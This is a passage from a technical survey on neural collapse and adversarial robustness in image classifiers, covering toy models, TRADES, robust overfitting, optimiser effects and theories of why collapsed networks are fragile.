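Compression contradicts the free-features argument, in which the simplex keeps its size at every radius, and it also seems to conflict with the theory of linear classifiers. Li and colleagues proved a lower bound on the length of the weights that grows like log t/(γ − c) after t steps, so a stronger attack tends to make the weights larger. In a test on four points in the plane, with c at 95% of the margin, the weights of the adversarially trained classifier grew much faster than those of the standard one, although its learning rate was ten times smaller. That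 theory has no penalty on the size of the weights, and a model that includes one shows how the two results can both hold.

### A two-class model of compression

Let each "image" be a single number, with one training image at +1 and one at −1. The feature is h(x) = wx, so the class means are +w and −w, and w is the size of the two-class simplex. An attacker who can move an image by ε brings the feature of the positive image down to w(1 − ε). Training with a logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) and a penalty of strength λ minimises

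log(1 + exp(−w(1 − ε))) + λw²/2.

The table gives the value of w at the minimum.

| ε | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.36 | 1.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 3.88 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 4.59 | 1.57 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 5.21 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

With a strong penalty, the simplex shrinks throughout. At λ = 0.1 it first grows slightly, and with a weak penalty it grows over most of the range. The attack affects w in two opposite ways. It lowers the scores of the perturbed images, which leaves more loss to remove and favours a larger w. But only the fraction 1 − ε of w remains after the attack, so each unit of w has less effect, which favours a smaller w.

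Write m = w(1 − ε) for the score of the perturbed image. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − ε)² = λm(1 + eᵐ), and therefore

w² = m / (λ(1 + eᵐ)).

The right-hand side is largest at m ≈ 1.28. As ε rises, m falls, so w grows until m reaches 1.28 and then shrinks. For λ above about 0.17, m starts below 1.28, so the simplex shrinks from the start. For λ = 0.1, w peaks at ε ≈ 0.23. With no penalty, the case Li and colleagues analysed, w grows without limit for every ε below 1.

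The perturbed simplex is simpler because its size is m, which falls at every λ. For λ = 0.1, m goes from 1.63 to 1.25, 0.78 and 0.18 across the rows of the table. So whether adversarial training compresses the simplex can depend on whether one measures clean or perturbed features.

The linear map is unrealistic in that it places clean and perturbed features wε apart, whereas adversarially trained networks bring them close together. If h is instead flat within ε of each training image and rises in a straight line with slope w between the two flat stretches, the clean and perturbed features coincide at ±w(1 − ε). If the penalty applies to the slope, the objective is unchanged, and the size of the simplex is m for both kinds of feature. The simplex therefore shrinks as the radius ε grows, for any positive λ, because h has a shorter distance over which to rise and a steeper slope incurs a larger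 penalty.

This is one plausible mechanism for compression, and it adds a penalty on steepness that the free-features model lacks. It is not necessarily the mechanism in the framework of Cao and colleagues. The penalty loosely represents weight decay, and a network with millions of weights has other ways to change its features. One test would be to repeat adversarial training at a fixed radius with several strengths of weight decay and measure both simplices. If the model is roughly right, compression should weaken as weight decay is reduced, and it should be clearer in the perturbed features than in the clean ones.

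### What a smaller simplex means for robustness

Compression need not make a network less robust, even though it reduces the feature margin, which is 0.745r for ten classes. The protection on images depends on r relative to the steepness of h, and adversarial training reduces that steepness in the directions that attacks use.

Two invented networks illustrate this. In the standardly trained one, r = 10 and the feature margin is 7.45. An attack moves a typical feature by 14.9, which is twice the margin and the full distance to another class mean. The adversarially trained network has a smaller simplex, with r = 4 and a margin of 2.98, but it is far more robust because the same attack moves a feature by only 0.8, about a quarter of the margin.

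Compression does not cause robustness either, since rescaling a fragile network's features and weights can shrink its simplex without changing any prediction. In the two-class model, the boundary stays at zero for every ε and λ, so the attacker always has to move an image by a distance of 1 to reach it, whatever the size of the simplex. The network's confidence does change. With λ = 0.1, the probability it gives to the correct class falls from 84% without an attack to 55% under an attack of ε = 0.8. A smaller simplex in a regularised network may similarly reflect less confident predictions, unless the last layer's weights have grown to compensate.

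Dividing the distance that an attack moves the features by r gives a more useful measure, because rescaling the features doesn't change it. For a feature that starts at its class mean in a ten-class simplex, any value below 0.745 guarantees that the predicted label stays the same, and moving all the way to another class mean gives 1.49. Reporting this ratio alongside r at each training radius would distinguish a simplex that has only shrunk from one where it is harder for an attack to move features to another class.

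## Cases in which collapse and robustness do not go together

Adversarial training makes networks form a simplex and withstand attacks on their training images, but each can occur without the other. Networks trained with TRADES withstand attacks without forming a simplex. Adversarially trained networks that have collapsed on their training images still misclassify most perturbed test images.

### TRADES networks without a simplex

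Su and colleagues trained their two architectures with TRADES (β = 6). Both terms of the loss approached zero, but the features did not collapse. The collapse statistics for both clean and perturbed images stayed roughly ten times as large as under adversarial training, and the class means did not approach a simplex even well into the terminal phase. The result was the same for l2 attacks, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. Su and colleagues concluded that collapse is not necessary for robust classification.

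A few robust networks without a simplex are enough to support the conclusion that robustness does not require one. It is still worth finding out why networks trained with TRADES lack a simplex, because the unconstrained features model predicts that they should have one. The TRADES loss adds a consistency penalty to the cross-entropy on clean images. The penalty is never negative, so the loss is at least as large as the cross-entropy, which is lowest only at a collapsed simplex. As in adversarial training, a network can reach that minimum by mapping every allowed perturbation of an image to its class's corner of the simplex, which makes the penalty zero. Every optimum of TRADES in this model therefore has collapsed clean features, so something outside the model must keep real networks from forming a simplex.

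The clean-loss term alone can't explain why networks trained with TRADES don't collapse. When β = 0, TRADES reduces to standard training on that term, and both architectures collapse.

The consistency penalty is a more likely cause. Adversarial training keeps pushing perturbed features towards the correct class as long as any loss remains. The penalty only compares the predictions on the clean and perturbed images, and has no effect once they agree, wherever the features lie. It may also hinder collapse, because a more confident prediction on the clean image can widen the gap between the two. Su and colleagues did not vary β or remove either term, so this explanation is untested.

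Convergence may also be incomplete, because the loss can be near zero before the features have settled. Suppose ten class means lie evenly spaced on a circle, 36 degrees apart, and each weight vector points along its class mean. The correct class always has the highest score, so lengthening the weights and features brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. When the product of the feature and weight lengths is 100, the loss is about 10⁻⁸, but the equal-angle statistic is 0.60. The consistency penalty is also zero if attacks don't move the features.

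The difference between adversarial training and TRADES may also simply reflect different training settings. Su and colleagues took their code for the two methods from different sources, and they don't report the weight decay for either. Weight decay strongly affects collapse in later experiments on optimisers, so I expect the easiest useful check would be to compare the methods under matched settings.

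A sweep of β from 0 to 6 would show whether collapse fades as the penalty grows. Replacing the penalty with ordinary cross-entropy on the perturbed images would keep both clean and perturbed images in the loss but remove the comparison between their predictions.

### Perturbed test images

On test images, Su and colleagues' adversarially trained networks had a robust accuracy below 40%, and the features of perturbed images did not form a simplex. Test features were even further from collapse than under standard training.

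Su and colleagues attribute the missing simplex to the low accuracy. Low accuracy explains the scatter within classes better than it explains the loss of equal angles. In the idealised ten-class attack, where misclassified features move in equal numbers to each of the wrong class means, an accuracy of 40% shrinks each true-label mean to a third of its clean length. NC1 rises to 72, but the ten means still form a perfect simplex. Something else must make the angles unequal, such as errors that concentrate on similar classes. Grouping the test features by predicted label would show whether they gather at the wrong class means or scatter between them, but Su and colleagues did not report this.

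### Robust overfitting

Part of the gap between training and test robustness appears late in training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) called this robust overfitting. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, robust test accuracy peaked shortly after the learning rate was first cut at epoch 100, then declined while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. The table converts the paper's error rates to accuracies.

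| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best robust test accuracy | Final robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | l∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | l2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | l∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | l2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | l∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | l2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

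The best figures slightly overstate performance because Rice and colleagues picked the best epoch using the test set. They also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, networks of different sizes, weight penalties and data augmentation. None of these clearly beat early stopping, though training with additional unlabelled data did better at some epochs. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the published result for TRADES.

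Robust overfitting and collapse both occur late in training, and Su and colleagues cut the learning rate at the same epochs, 100 and 150. But robustness starts to decline well before the terminal phase, while the robust training loss still has far to fall. Full collapse therefore can't have caused the decline to start, and a network stopped at its most robust epoch has probably not collapsed fully. Collapse develops gradually, however, so its early stages could still contribute to the decline.

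TRADES provides stronger evidence against collapse as the cause of robust overfitting, because networks trained with it can overfit without a collapsed last layer. When Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with TRADES until it converged, its robust test accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Su and colleagues also saw substantial robust overfitting in their TRADES networks, which had no simplex.

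At the end of Su and colleagues' adversarial training runs, however, robust test accuracy and the NC2 statistic both rose again, so robustness recovered as the test features moved further from a simplex. This would fit the idea that collapse is harmful, but Su and colleagues mention it only briefly in an appendix and don't say which NC2 statistic they mean. If it is the one for equal lengths, longer features alone could explain the statistic's rise.

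### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, proposed an explanation for robust overfitting that is relevant to collapse. They argue that networks first learn features that several classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks, and later stop using them. They measure each feature as a single coordinate of the last-layer vector.

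For an image of class i, they multiply each coordinate of the feature vector by the matching entry of the class's weight vector:

A_i = (h₁w_{i,1}, …, h_p w_{i,p}).

Each entry shows how much one coordinate contributes to the class's score. Wei and colleagues average these vectors over the perturbed test images of each class, compute the cosine for each ordered pair of different classes, and add up the positive values to get the class attribution similarity. Ten classes give 90 such pairs, so the total can't exceed 90. A high value means the network relies on the same coordinates for different classes.

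The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with a pre-activation ResNet18 trained for 200 epochs. At a radius of 8/255, the most robust checkpoint came at epoch 108.

| Training radius | Measure | Epoch 10 | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Similarity | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 8/255 | Robust accuracy | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | Similarity | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
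| 12/255 | Robust accuracy | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | Similarity | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |
| 16/255 | Robust accuracy | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

With a radius of 8/255, the average positive cosine similarity fell from about 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the end of training. Wei and colleagues found the same drop on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, under l2 attacks, and in a small vision transformer. With a radius of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, the similarity hardly changed.

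However, similarity doesn't track robustness throughout training. The last checkpoint at 8/255 was more robust than the one at epoch 10, although its similarity was little more than half as high. Low similarity is also normal in standard training, where clean test accuracy doesn't decline comparably.

The proposed explanation is that ordinary labels, which assign all the probability to one class, can lead the network to rely less on features that classes share. A wheel, for example, helps to distinguish an automobile from a frog, but it also raises the score for trucks. Once the loss is small, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels.

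A toy model makes this precise. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another feature. A feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an absent one is zero. A linear classifier gives weight w₁ to the class-specific features and w₂ to the shared ones. Minimising the worst-case gap between the strongest wrong score and the correct one, with a weight penalty of strength λ, gives

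w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ and w₂ = max(0, μ − 2ε − σ/√π)/λ.

The extra term σ/√π appears because each wrong class shares a feature with the true class, and random variation in those features favours whichever wrong class is stronger. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, training stops using the shared features once ε exceeds 0.36. But under attack at ε = 0.4, the true class would outscore a given wrong class about 71% of the time if both kinds of feature had equal weight, compared with about 66% without the shared features.

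The model explains why minimising a robust loss can discard useful features. But it has no finite training set, so it can't reproduce the defining pattern of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy rises on training images and falls on test images. Wei and colleagues suggest that memorisation of the training images also contributes to this overfitting.

### Soft labels

Soft labels spread some probability over the wrong classes. In knowledge distillation, these probabilities come from another network, the teacher, which might label a photograph as 90% automobile and 8% truck. Training then penalizes the network less for relying on wheels, because the target for trucks is no longer zero. Wei and colleagues found that similarity differed little between the best and last checkpoints when they combined adversarial training with distillation. They cite earlier work in which soft labels raised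 robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%.

In place of distillation, the toy model used label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same small probability. With 10% smoothing, training stops using shared features at a radius of 0.41 instead of 0.36. In real networks, the gains from uniform smoothing look small. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), it added 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points to robust accuracy for two fast training methods. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) found that doubling the smoothing from 0.1 to 0.2 helped one architecture by 0.2% and hurt another by the same amount. The teacher's information about which classes resemble each other may therefore matter more than the softness of the labels.

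### Whether collapse removes shared features

Wei and colleagues measured none of the collapse statistics, so any link between their results and collapse has to come from the geometry. A perfect simplex doesn't rule out shared features. Suppose a ten-class network has one coordinate for every possible group of three classes, 120 in all. Each training image has the value 1 on coordinates whose group contains its class and 0 on the rest. All images of a class then have the same features, and every pair of classes overlaps equally, so the centred class means form a simplex. With weights aligned to those means, NC1 to NC4 hold exactly. Yet each coordinate is shared by three classes, and the similarity score on these images is 20. With one coordinate per class the score would be 0, and with groups of four it would be 30, above the peak of 25.6 that Wei and colleagues measured.

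Collapse could still discourage the feature sharing that occurs in photographs. The example works because every pair of classes overlaps equally, whereas automobiles have more in common with trucks than with frogs. A network that preserves this unevenness will usually violate NC2 unless other coordinates compensate. But the same loss drives features towards a simplex and, according to Wei and colleagues, penalises shared features. The evidence therefore fits the loss causing both the collapse and the harm at least as well as it fits collapse causing the harm.

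Comparing two kinds of soft label could help separate these possibilities. Uniform smoothing gives all wrong classes the same probability and should still favour a simplex, while a teacher model's uneven labels should distort it. If both reduced robust overfitting equally, the simplex probably would not be the cause of that overfitting.

### Requirements for a controlled test

A direct test would vary the amount of collapse while keeping the architecture, training images, training schedule and clean accuracy the same. For adversarially trained networks, the training attack and robust training accuracy would also have to match. Networks with standard training would need attacks with a radius well below 8/255, so that some accuracy is left to compare. AutoAttack combines several attacks, which reduces the dependence on any one of them, but *CÆNL* points out that its results still require a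 stated norm, radius and preprocessing.

One way to vary collapse is to add a loss that suppresses it. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) did this with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 to study generalisation. But the network with suppressed collapse trained for 250 epochs on 40,000 images, and the standard one for 400 epochs on 50,000, so attacking these two networks would not isolate the effect of collapse on robustness.

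### Optimiser choice as a control

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, found a more promising way to vary collapse. They compared optimisers that apply weight decay differently, using about 3,900 training runs, mainly with small ResNet and VGG networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Adam uses coupled weight decay, which means it adds the decay to the gradient before dividing each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. AdamW uses decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly. Networks trained with Adam often collapsed, but those trained with AdamW did not reach full collapse.

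The closest thing to a controlled comparison is an experiment by Zhao and colleagues with a ResNet9 on MNIST. They moved gradually from AdamW to Adam by increasing the coupled share of the weight decay while keeping the total at 0.0005. NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, but validation accuracy hardly changed. In another comparison, two networks trained with different momentum reached almost the same training loss but different degrees of collapse. This supports the suspicion that a near-zero TRADES loss is weak evidence that the features have settled.

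Zhao and colleagues did not attack any of these networks, and no published study appears to have measured robustness while varying collapse through the optimiser. Such a study would need to distinguish which part of collapse changes. Their theory concerns a condition they call NC0, that the weight vectors of all classes sum to zero, which full collapse requires. Under cross-entropy, the gradients of these vectors cancel when added across classes, so with stochastic gradient descent only weight decay changes the sum of the vectors, shrinking it towards zero. In a simplified version of AdamW that uses only the signs of the gradients, one class's weight moves up while each of the other nine moves down by the same amount, so the changes no longer cancel and the sum settles at a non-zero value.

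NC0 cannot affect robustness by itself. Adding the same vector u to every weight vector adds the same number, ⟨u, h⟩, to every score, so the predicted probabilities, the loss and the gradient that PGD follows stay the same on both clean and perturbed images. The change can still make NC3 look much worse. If u has the same length as the class-specific part of each weight vector, NC3 rises from zero to 0.77 on the scale that Zhao and colleagues use, where unrelated weights and class means score about 1.41.

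For each optimiser, the table compares a run with matched settings on FashionMNIST to the run that achieved the lowest NC3. The NC1 and NC2 formulas differ from those of Su and colleagues.

| Optimiser | Run | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Matched settings | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | Matched settings | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Adam | Lowest NC3 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | Lowest NC3 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

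With matched settings, AdamW gave looser clusters and a less regular simplex than Adam, and these differences are worth testing under attack. But AdamW's lowest-NC3 run had tighter clusters and a more regular simplex than Adam, and only its weights were less well aligned. Some of that misalignment may come from a vector shared by all the class weights, which has no effect on predictions. A robustness study should therefore subtract the average weight vector before computing NC3, and also choose runs that differ in NC1 or NC2.

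Weight decay also complicates the comparison because it may change robustness independently of collapse. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that small changes in weight decay can greatly affect robustness. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.99% to 44.06% for one fast training method and from 44.24% to 45.66% for another. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) suggests that smaller weights may help reduce robust overfitting. However, *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* found no gain from raising or lowering weight decay in either of its two architectures. Keeping the total weight decay fixed, as Zhao and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve the problem, because Adam rescales the coupled part and the weights may still differ in size. Changing momentum at a fixed weight decay would be a second way to vary collapse.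 If robustness followed the degree of collapse under both methods, weight decay alone would be a less likely explanation.

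## Theories of why collapsed networks are fragile, 2022 to 2026

By the last layer, a collapsed network has discarded nearly everything that distinguishes training images of the same class. Since 2022, several theories have attributed adversarial fragility to the information networks discard in earlier layers. Most of the proofs cover only two-layer or linear networks on artificial data, and few of the papers refer to neural collapse. The theories are still relevant because they explain how two networks can behave alike on the training images but respond very differently to an attack.

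### Margins that do not protect the input

For a linear classifier, maximising the margin is the same as maximising robustness to l2 attacks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proved that this equivalence can fail for a network with one hidden layer, whose output is a weighted sum of ReLU neurons, each computing max(0, w·x + b). Once such a network classifies its training data correctly, gradient descent with very small steps drives it towards a solution that satisfies the KKT conditions for the largest margin. But this margin measures the output relative to the size of the parameters, so it need not correspond to a distance between inputs.

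Their theorem concerns m training points of length √d in d dimensions, which have two labels and are nearly orthogonal. A network with one neuron per point can classify such data robustly, so that changing its prediction on any training point takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d. Yet if neither label is rare, a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/m) fools every network that satisfies the KKT conditions. The same perturbation, up to sign, works on every training point, and it is a multiple of the sum of the positive points minus the sum of the negative ones.

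Vardi and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with d orthogonal points, half for each label. In one network, each neuron has the weight vector 2x_i/d and a bias of −1. The bias acts as a threshold, so the neuron responds only to inputs near its own point. Flipping a label then takes a perturbation of length at least √d/2, or about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions. A second network has no biases and weights half as large. Its outputs at the training points are the same and its parameters are smaller, so its margin is larger. But at each training point, all the other neurons are now exactly at the threshold of activation. An attacker can flip the label by slightly activating every neuron of the wrong label, and a perturbation of length 2√2 (about 2.8) is enough in any dimension.

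The thresholds reduce the margin because they require larger parameters. In 3,072 dimensions, they make the squared length of the parameter vector about 55 times larger, even when the two layers are rescaled to make the parameters as small as possible. Maximising the margin therefore works against the biases that make this network robust.

Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on random points on a sphere in up to 1,000 dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions the theorem covers only a handful of random points, but with about 31,600 training points, a single short perturbation still flipped the classification of every point on the margin. At least 92% of the training points lay on the margin. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

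Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to test data. Their points come from k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d, Gaussian noise around each centre and one label per cluster. About k ln²d training examples are enough for the trained network to classify new points correctly, but a perturbation proportional to √(d/k) changes its prediction for almost all of them. The classes are far enough apart for robust classification, since a robust network could withstand perturbations of size √d/8. If the clusters are tight, even the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, withstands perturbations proportional to √d. This result is purely theoretical, and neither it nor the 2022 theorem involves neural collapse.

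### Feature averaging

These theorems show that the trained network is fragile, but they don't identify the function it computes. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that each neuron lines up with the average of the centres of all clusters that share a label. The network's first layer would then merge the clusters that share a label.

An example shows the drawback of averaging. It has 100 clusters, 50 for each label, whose centres have length R and lie at right angles to one another. An input's component along centre k, divided by R, is u_k. An averaging network adds up the 50 components for each label and subtracts one sum from the other. At the centre of the first cluster, u_1 is 1 and the other components are zero, so the score is 1.

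An attacker can lower each of the 50 components for the correct label by 0.01 and raise each of the other 50 by 0.01. This reduces the score by 100 × 0.01 = 1, to zero, and any further movement in the same direction flips the label. The perturbation has length √100 × 0.01R, or 0.1R. A rule that assigns each input to the nearest cluster changes its answer only when the input has moved halfway to a centre with the other label. The centres are √2R apart, so this takes a perturbation of length 0.71R.

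Random noise has little effect on the averaging network. In 10,000 dimensions, Gaussian noise of length R, ten times as long as the attack, typically changes the network's score by only 0.1. Su and colleagues found the same contrast between noise and attacks in collapsed networks. The averaging network also in effect applies the nearest-class-centre rule to the raw inputs, since it compares an input with the mean of each label. NC4 therefore does not protect a network that effectively applies this rule before it has separated the clusters.

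In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024; not the Li and colleagues who analysed adversarial training in 2019) proved the conjecture in a slightly different setting. They fixed the second layer, started the first layer from very small random weights and followed gradient descent for a finite number of steps. Each neuron's weights approached a multiple of the sum of the cluster centres for its label, with a negligible bias. Clean accuracy was nearly perfect, but robust accuracy was nearly zero at a radius proportional to √(d/k). The proof requires d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰. For ten clusters, that would mean ten billion dimensions if the unstated constant were one, but their simulations showed the same pattern with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

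When Li and colleagues trained a network on finer labels, so that it predicted each input's cluster instead of the cluster's label, each neuron aligned with a single cluster centre. The resulting two-label classifier withstood perturbations of size proportional to √d. Fine labels alone don't guarantee this robustness, because Li and colleagues also constructed a network that classifies every cluster correctly and is still fragile. Gradient descent does not converge to that network, so its implicit bias improves robustness when the labels are fine, although it reduces robustness when they are coarse.

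They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by merging the first five classes into one label and the other five into another. ResNet18 networks trained on all ten classes then withstood l2 PGD attacks on the two-label task better than networks trained on two labels. Sorting MNIST digits into odd and even gave the same result. Ten labels are still far too few to make a network robust to ordinary attacks, as Su and colleagues' results show. Averaging may continue within each class, because photographs of cats differ in many ways that the label doesn't capture, but these experiments did not test that.

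In another experiment, closer to neural collapse, Li and colleagues took a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and used the class means of its last-layer features as the cluster centres, citing the 2020 collapse paper. They then trained new layers on top. When the ten classes were grouped under two labels, the weights aligned about equally with all five class means that shared a label.

If the ten class means formed a perfect simplex of radius r, this averaging would leave each mean 0.33r from the boundary, compared with 0.745r for a classifier that separated all ten classes. Averaging can therefore reduce the feature margin by more than half even when the features are perfectly collapsed.

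### A different activation

Min and Vidal proposed changing the activation to prevent averaging. Their polynomial ReLU raises a neuron's response to the power p and divides it by ‖w‖^(p−1), so inputs that point only slightly in the neuron's direction get a much weaker response. In the 100-cluster example, the attack of length 0.1R leaves the correct neuron with a component of 0.99. With p = 3 and one neuron per cluster, that neuron responds with 0.99³, or 0.97. The 50 neurons for the wrong label respond with 0.01³ each, or 0.00005 in total, so spreading an attack thinly over many directions no longer works.

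Min and Vidal proved that this classifier withstands attacks of up to almost 0.71R when p is at least 2. They did not prove that training finds it, but conjectured that it does when p is at least 3. They supported the conjecture with an analysis of early training on only the cluster centres and with simulations using ten clusters.

In a test on real data, Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Networks with a higher p kept more accuracy under l∞ attacks, but their neurons did not learn individual digits, as the theory would have led one to expect they would. Their hidden features had a much higher stable rank, a rough count of the directions the features occupy. Min and Vidal describe these features as collapsing less and suspect that this explains the robustness. However, they did not measure NC1, and the 100-cluster data show that features can collapse without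 any loss of robustness.

### Four networks on the same data

The table compares four networks on the 100 cluster centres. The scatter ratio is tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B), the simpler measure of NC1, where the two labels define the classes.

| Network | Last-layer features | Scatter ratio | Change that flips a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Two points | 0 | 0.10R |
| One neuron per cluster, without thresholds | 100 points | 98 | 0.14R |
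| One neuron per cluster, with thresholds | 100 points | 98 | 0.71R |
| One neuron per cluster, with thresholds, then a layer that adds up the neurons of each label | Two points | 0 | 0.71R |

The extra layer in the last row computes two sums, and the output subtracts one from the other. The network in the row above combines the same neurons in a single step, so the two networks give the same score on every input, attacked or not. The extra layer reduces the stable rank of the features from 100 to 2 and makes them collapse completely, but does not affect robustness.

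Both collapsed networks map the centres to a two-class simplex, but one is seven times as robust as the other. The networks without collapse differ almost as much in robustness. In this example, the thresholds cause the difference, and they take effect before the features merge.

The NC1 statistic that Su and colleagues used is zero for all four networks, because the 100 separate points scatter only at right angles to the line between the two class means. A study of merged clusters would therefore need the simpler ratio or a similar measure.

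### Feature compression

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with an optimal classifier, which in its analysis assigns each input to the nearest data point. Feature compression here means that a network bases its decision on a small part of the difference between two classes. It is unrelated to simplex compression, in which the class means shrink under adversarial training.

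Their first theorem uses d random points in d dimensions, with Gaussian coordinates and a separate class for each point. They assume that the network outputs 1 for the correct class of each point and 0 for the others, and their proof treats the network as linear. These conditions determine the weights. The weight vector for a class must be perpendicular to every other class's point, so it responds only to the part of its own point that is perpendicular to all the others. That part has an average length of about 0.8 in any dimension, while the whole point has a length of about √d.

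A perturbation of bounded length can change the network's answer, while the optimal classifier in d dimensions withstands perturbations of length up to about √(d/2), or about 39 when d is 3,072. The network is therefore only about 1/√d as robust as the optimal classifier.

The size of this gap depends on having as many points as dimensions. With half as many points, a linear network could fit them in many ways, and the solution with the smallest weights would withstand a change of about 28. The theorem shows how large the gap can be when only one linear solution fits the data, but it doesn't show that networks are usually so constrained.

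Another theorem by Gao and colleagues assumes something very similar to neural collapse, although they do not mention the term. The theorem uses 2^d points x = Az, where A is a random matrix and z is a list of d plus and minus ones whose last entry is the label. It assumes that a linear network gives all 2^(d−1) points of a class exactly the same outputs, so the outputs collapse to a two-class simplex.

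To do this, the network must discard every direction spanned by the first d − 1 columns of A. Only part of the last column remains, again with an average length of about 0.8. A bounded perturbation flips the label, even though the two classes are at least α√d apart for some constant α.

Perfect collapse can force a linear network to be fragile. A nonlinear network could avoid this by finding the data point nearest to the input and giving the output for that point's label. Its outputs would be just as collapsed, but it would withstand input changes of size proportional to √d.

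To test this theorem, Gao and colleagues trained linear networks in 12 dimensions. Of 50 runs, 20 reached perfect training accuracy, and in 18 of those the weights pointed almost exactly in the predicted direction. The theory predicted that these 18 networks would have, on average, 33% of the optimal robustness, and the measured average was 36%.

The argument for nonlinear networks is less formal. Let g be the gap between the scores of two classes. The attacker follows the gradient of g, while the optimal classifier compares the input with the nearest image of the other class. If θ is the angle between the gradient and the line from the input to that image, moving along the line changes g only |cos θ| times as fast as following the gradient. An attack along the gradient should therefore need only about |cos θ| times the distance needed along the line, if the gradient's length doesn't change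 much along the way.

The theory's tests on images are small. For four ImageNet photographs of English springers, an attack had to move the image by 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest photograph of an Afghan hound. The theory predicted 3% to 8%, but for one pair its prediction was less than half the measured value. For five MNIST images of the digit 7, the prediction was fairly close for four and less than half the measured value for the other.

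The attacks included the fast gradient sign method, which can greatly overstate the smallest perturbation needed to change a network's prediction. Half the distance between two photographs may also be a poor estimate of the perturbation an optimal classifier could withstand. These results support the idea that a network's gradient often points away from the difference between classes, but they are too limited to establish a root cause.

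### Interference between features

Another theory attributes fragility to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Suppose a layer with 50 dimensions represents 100 concepts along random directions, and the network reads the strength of a concept by projecting onto its direction. Two random directions in 50 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.11. If an attacker can raise or lower the strength of every concept by up to ε, they can change the reading for any one concept by about 12ε. With 100 dimensions and orthogonal directions, they could change the reading by only ε.

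In the superposition research mentioned earlier, the perturbations that PGD found in synthetic models aligned with the best perturbations predicted from the overlap between features. Successful attacks on image classifiers also showed the predicted structure. The theory offers an explanation for why one attack often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar data develop similar patterns of overlap.

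The simplex itself makes classes share dimensions, because it fits C class means into C − 1 dimensions, but the overlap is small and equal for every pair of classes. With ten classes, moving a feature along one class's weight vector until that class's score rises by 1 lowers every other score by 0.11. Because this overlap is even, it cannot explain why attacks favour some wrong classes over others. That preference must come from the map between image and feature, where concepts may overlap unevenly.

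### Compressible weights

Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, call a network's weight matrix compressible if a few of its rows, or a few of its singular values, account for most of its size. Engineers value compressibility because they can prune the rest to save computation.

However, the remaining directions become very sensitive. For example, if the squared entries of a 100 × 100 matrix add up to 100 and its singular values are all equal, each singular value is 1 and the matrix doesn't lengthen any input. If the sum is the same but only four singular values are nonzero, and those four are equal, each of them is 5. An attacker who finds one of those four directions can add a perturbation that the matrix makes five times longer.

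Barsbey and colleagues combine such matrix bounds into an upper bound on the feature map's Lipschitz constant, which collapse does not determine. The bound includes a term for how well successive layers align, because amplifying a direction in one layer does no harm if the next layer discards it.

An upper bound can rise without the true constant rising. In the example with four singular values, their bound for the matrix is 25, although the matrix stretches no input by more than a factor of 5. The evidence that compressible networks are more fragile therefore comes from their experiments. They report that the fragility appears whether regularisation, architecture or training dynamics made the weights compressible. It also persists under adversarial training and contributes to universal perturbations, which fool a network on many different images.

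NC3 makes the last weight matrix compressible too. With ten classes and 512 feature dimensions, the matrix has only nine nonzero singular values, all equal. But this is the most even spread possible for a matrix of that rank, and the Lipschitz bound of Barsbey and colleagues excludes the last layer. Their result concerns the earlier layers, whose weights NC1 to NC4 do not determine.

### Whether compression is the same as NC1

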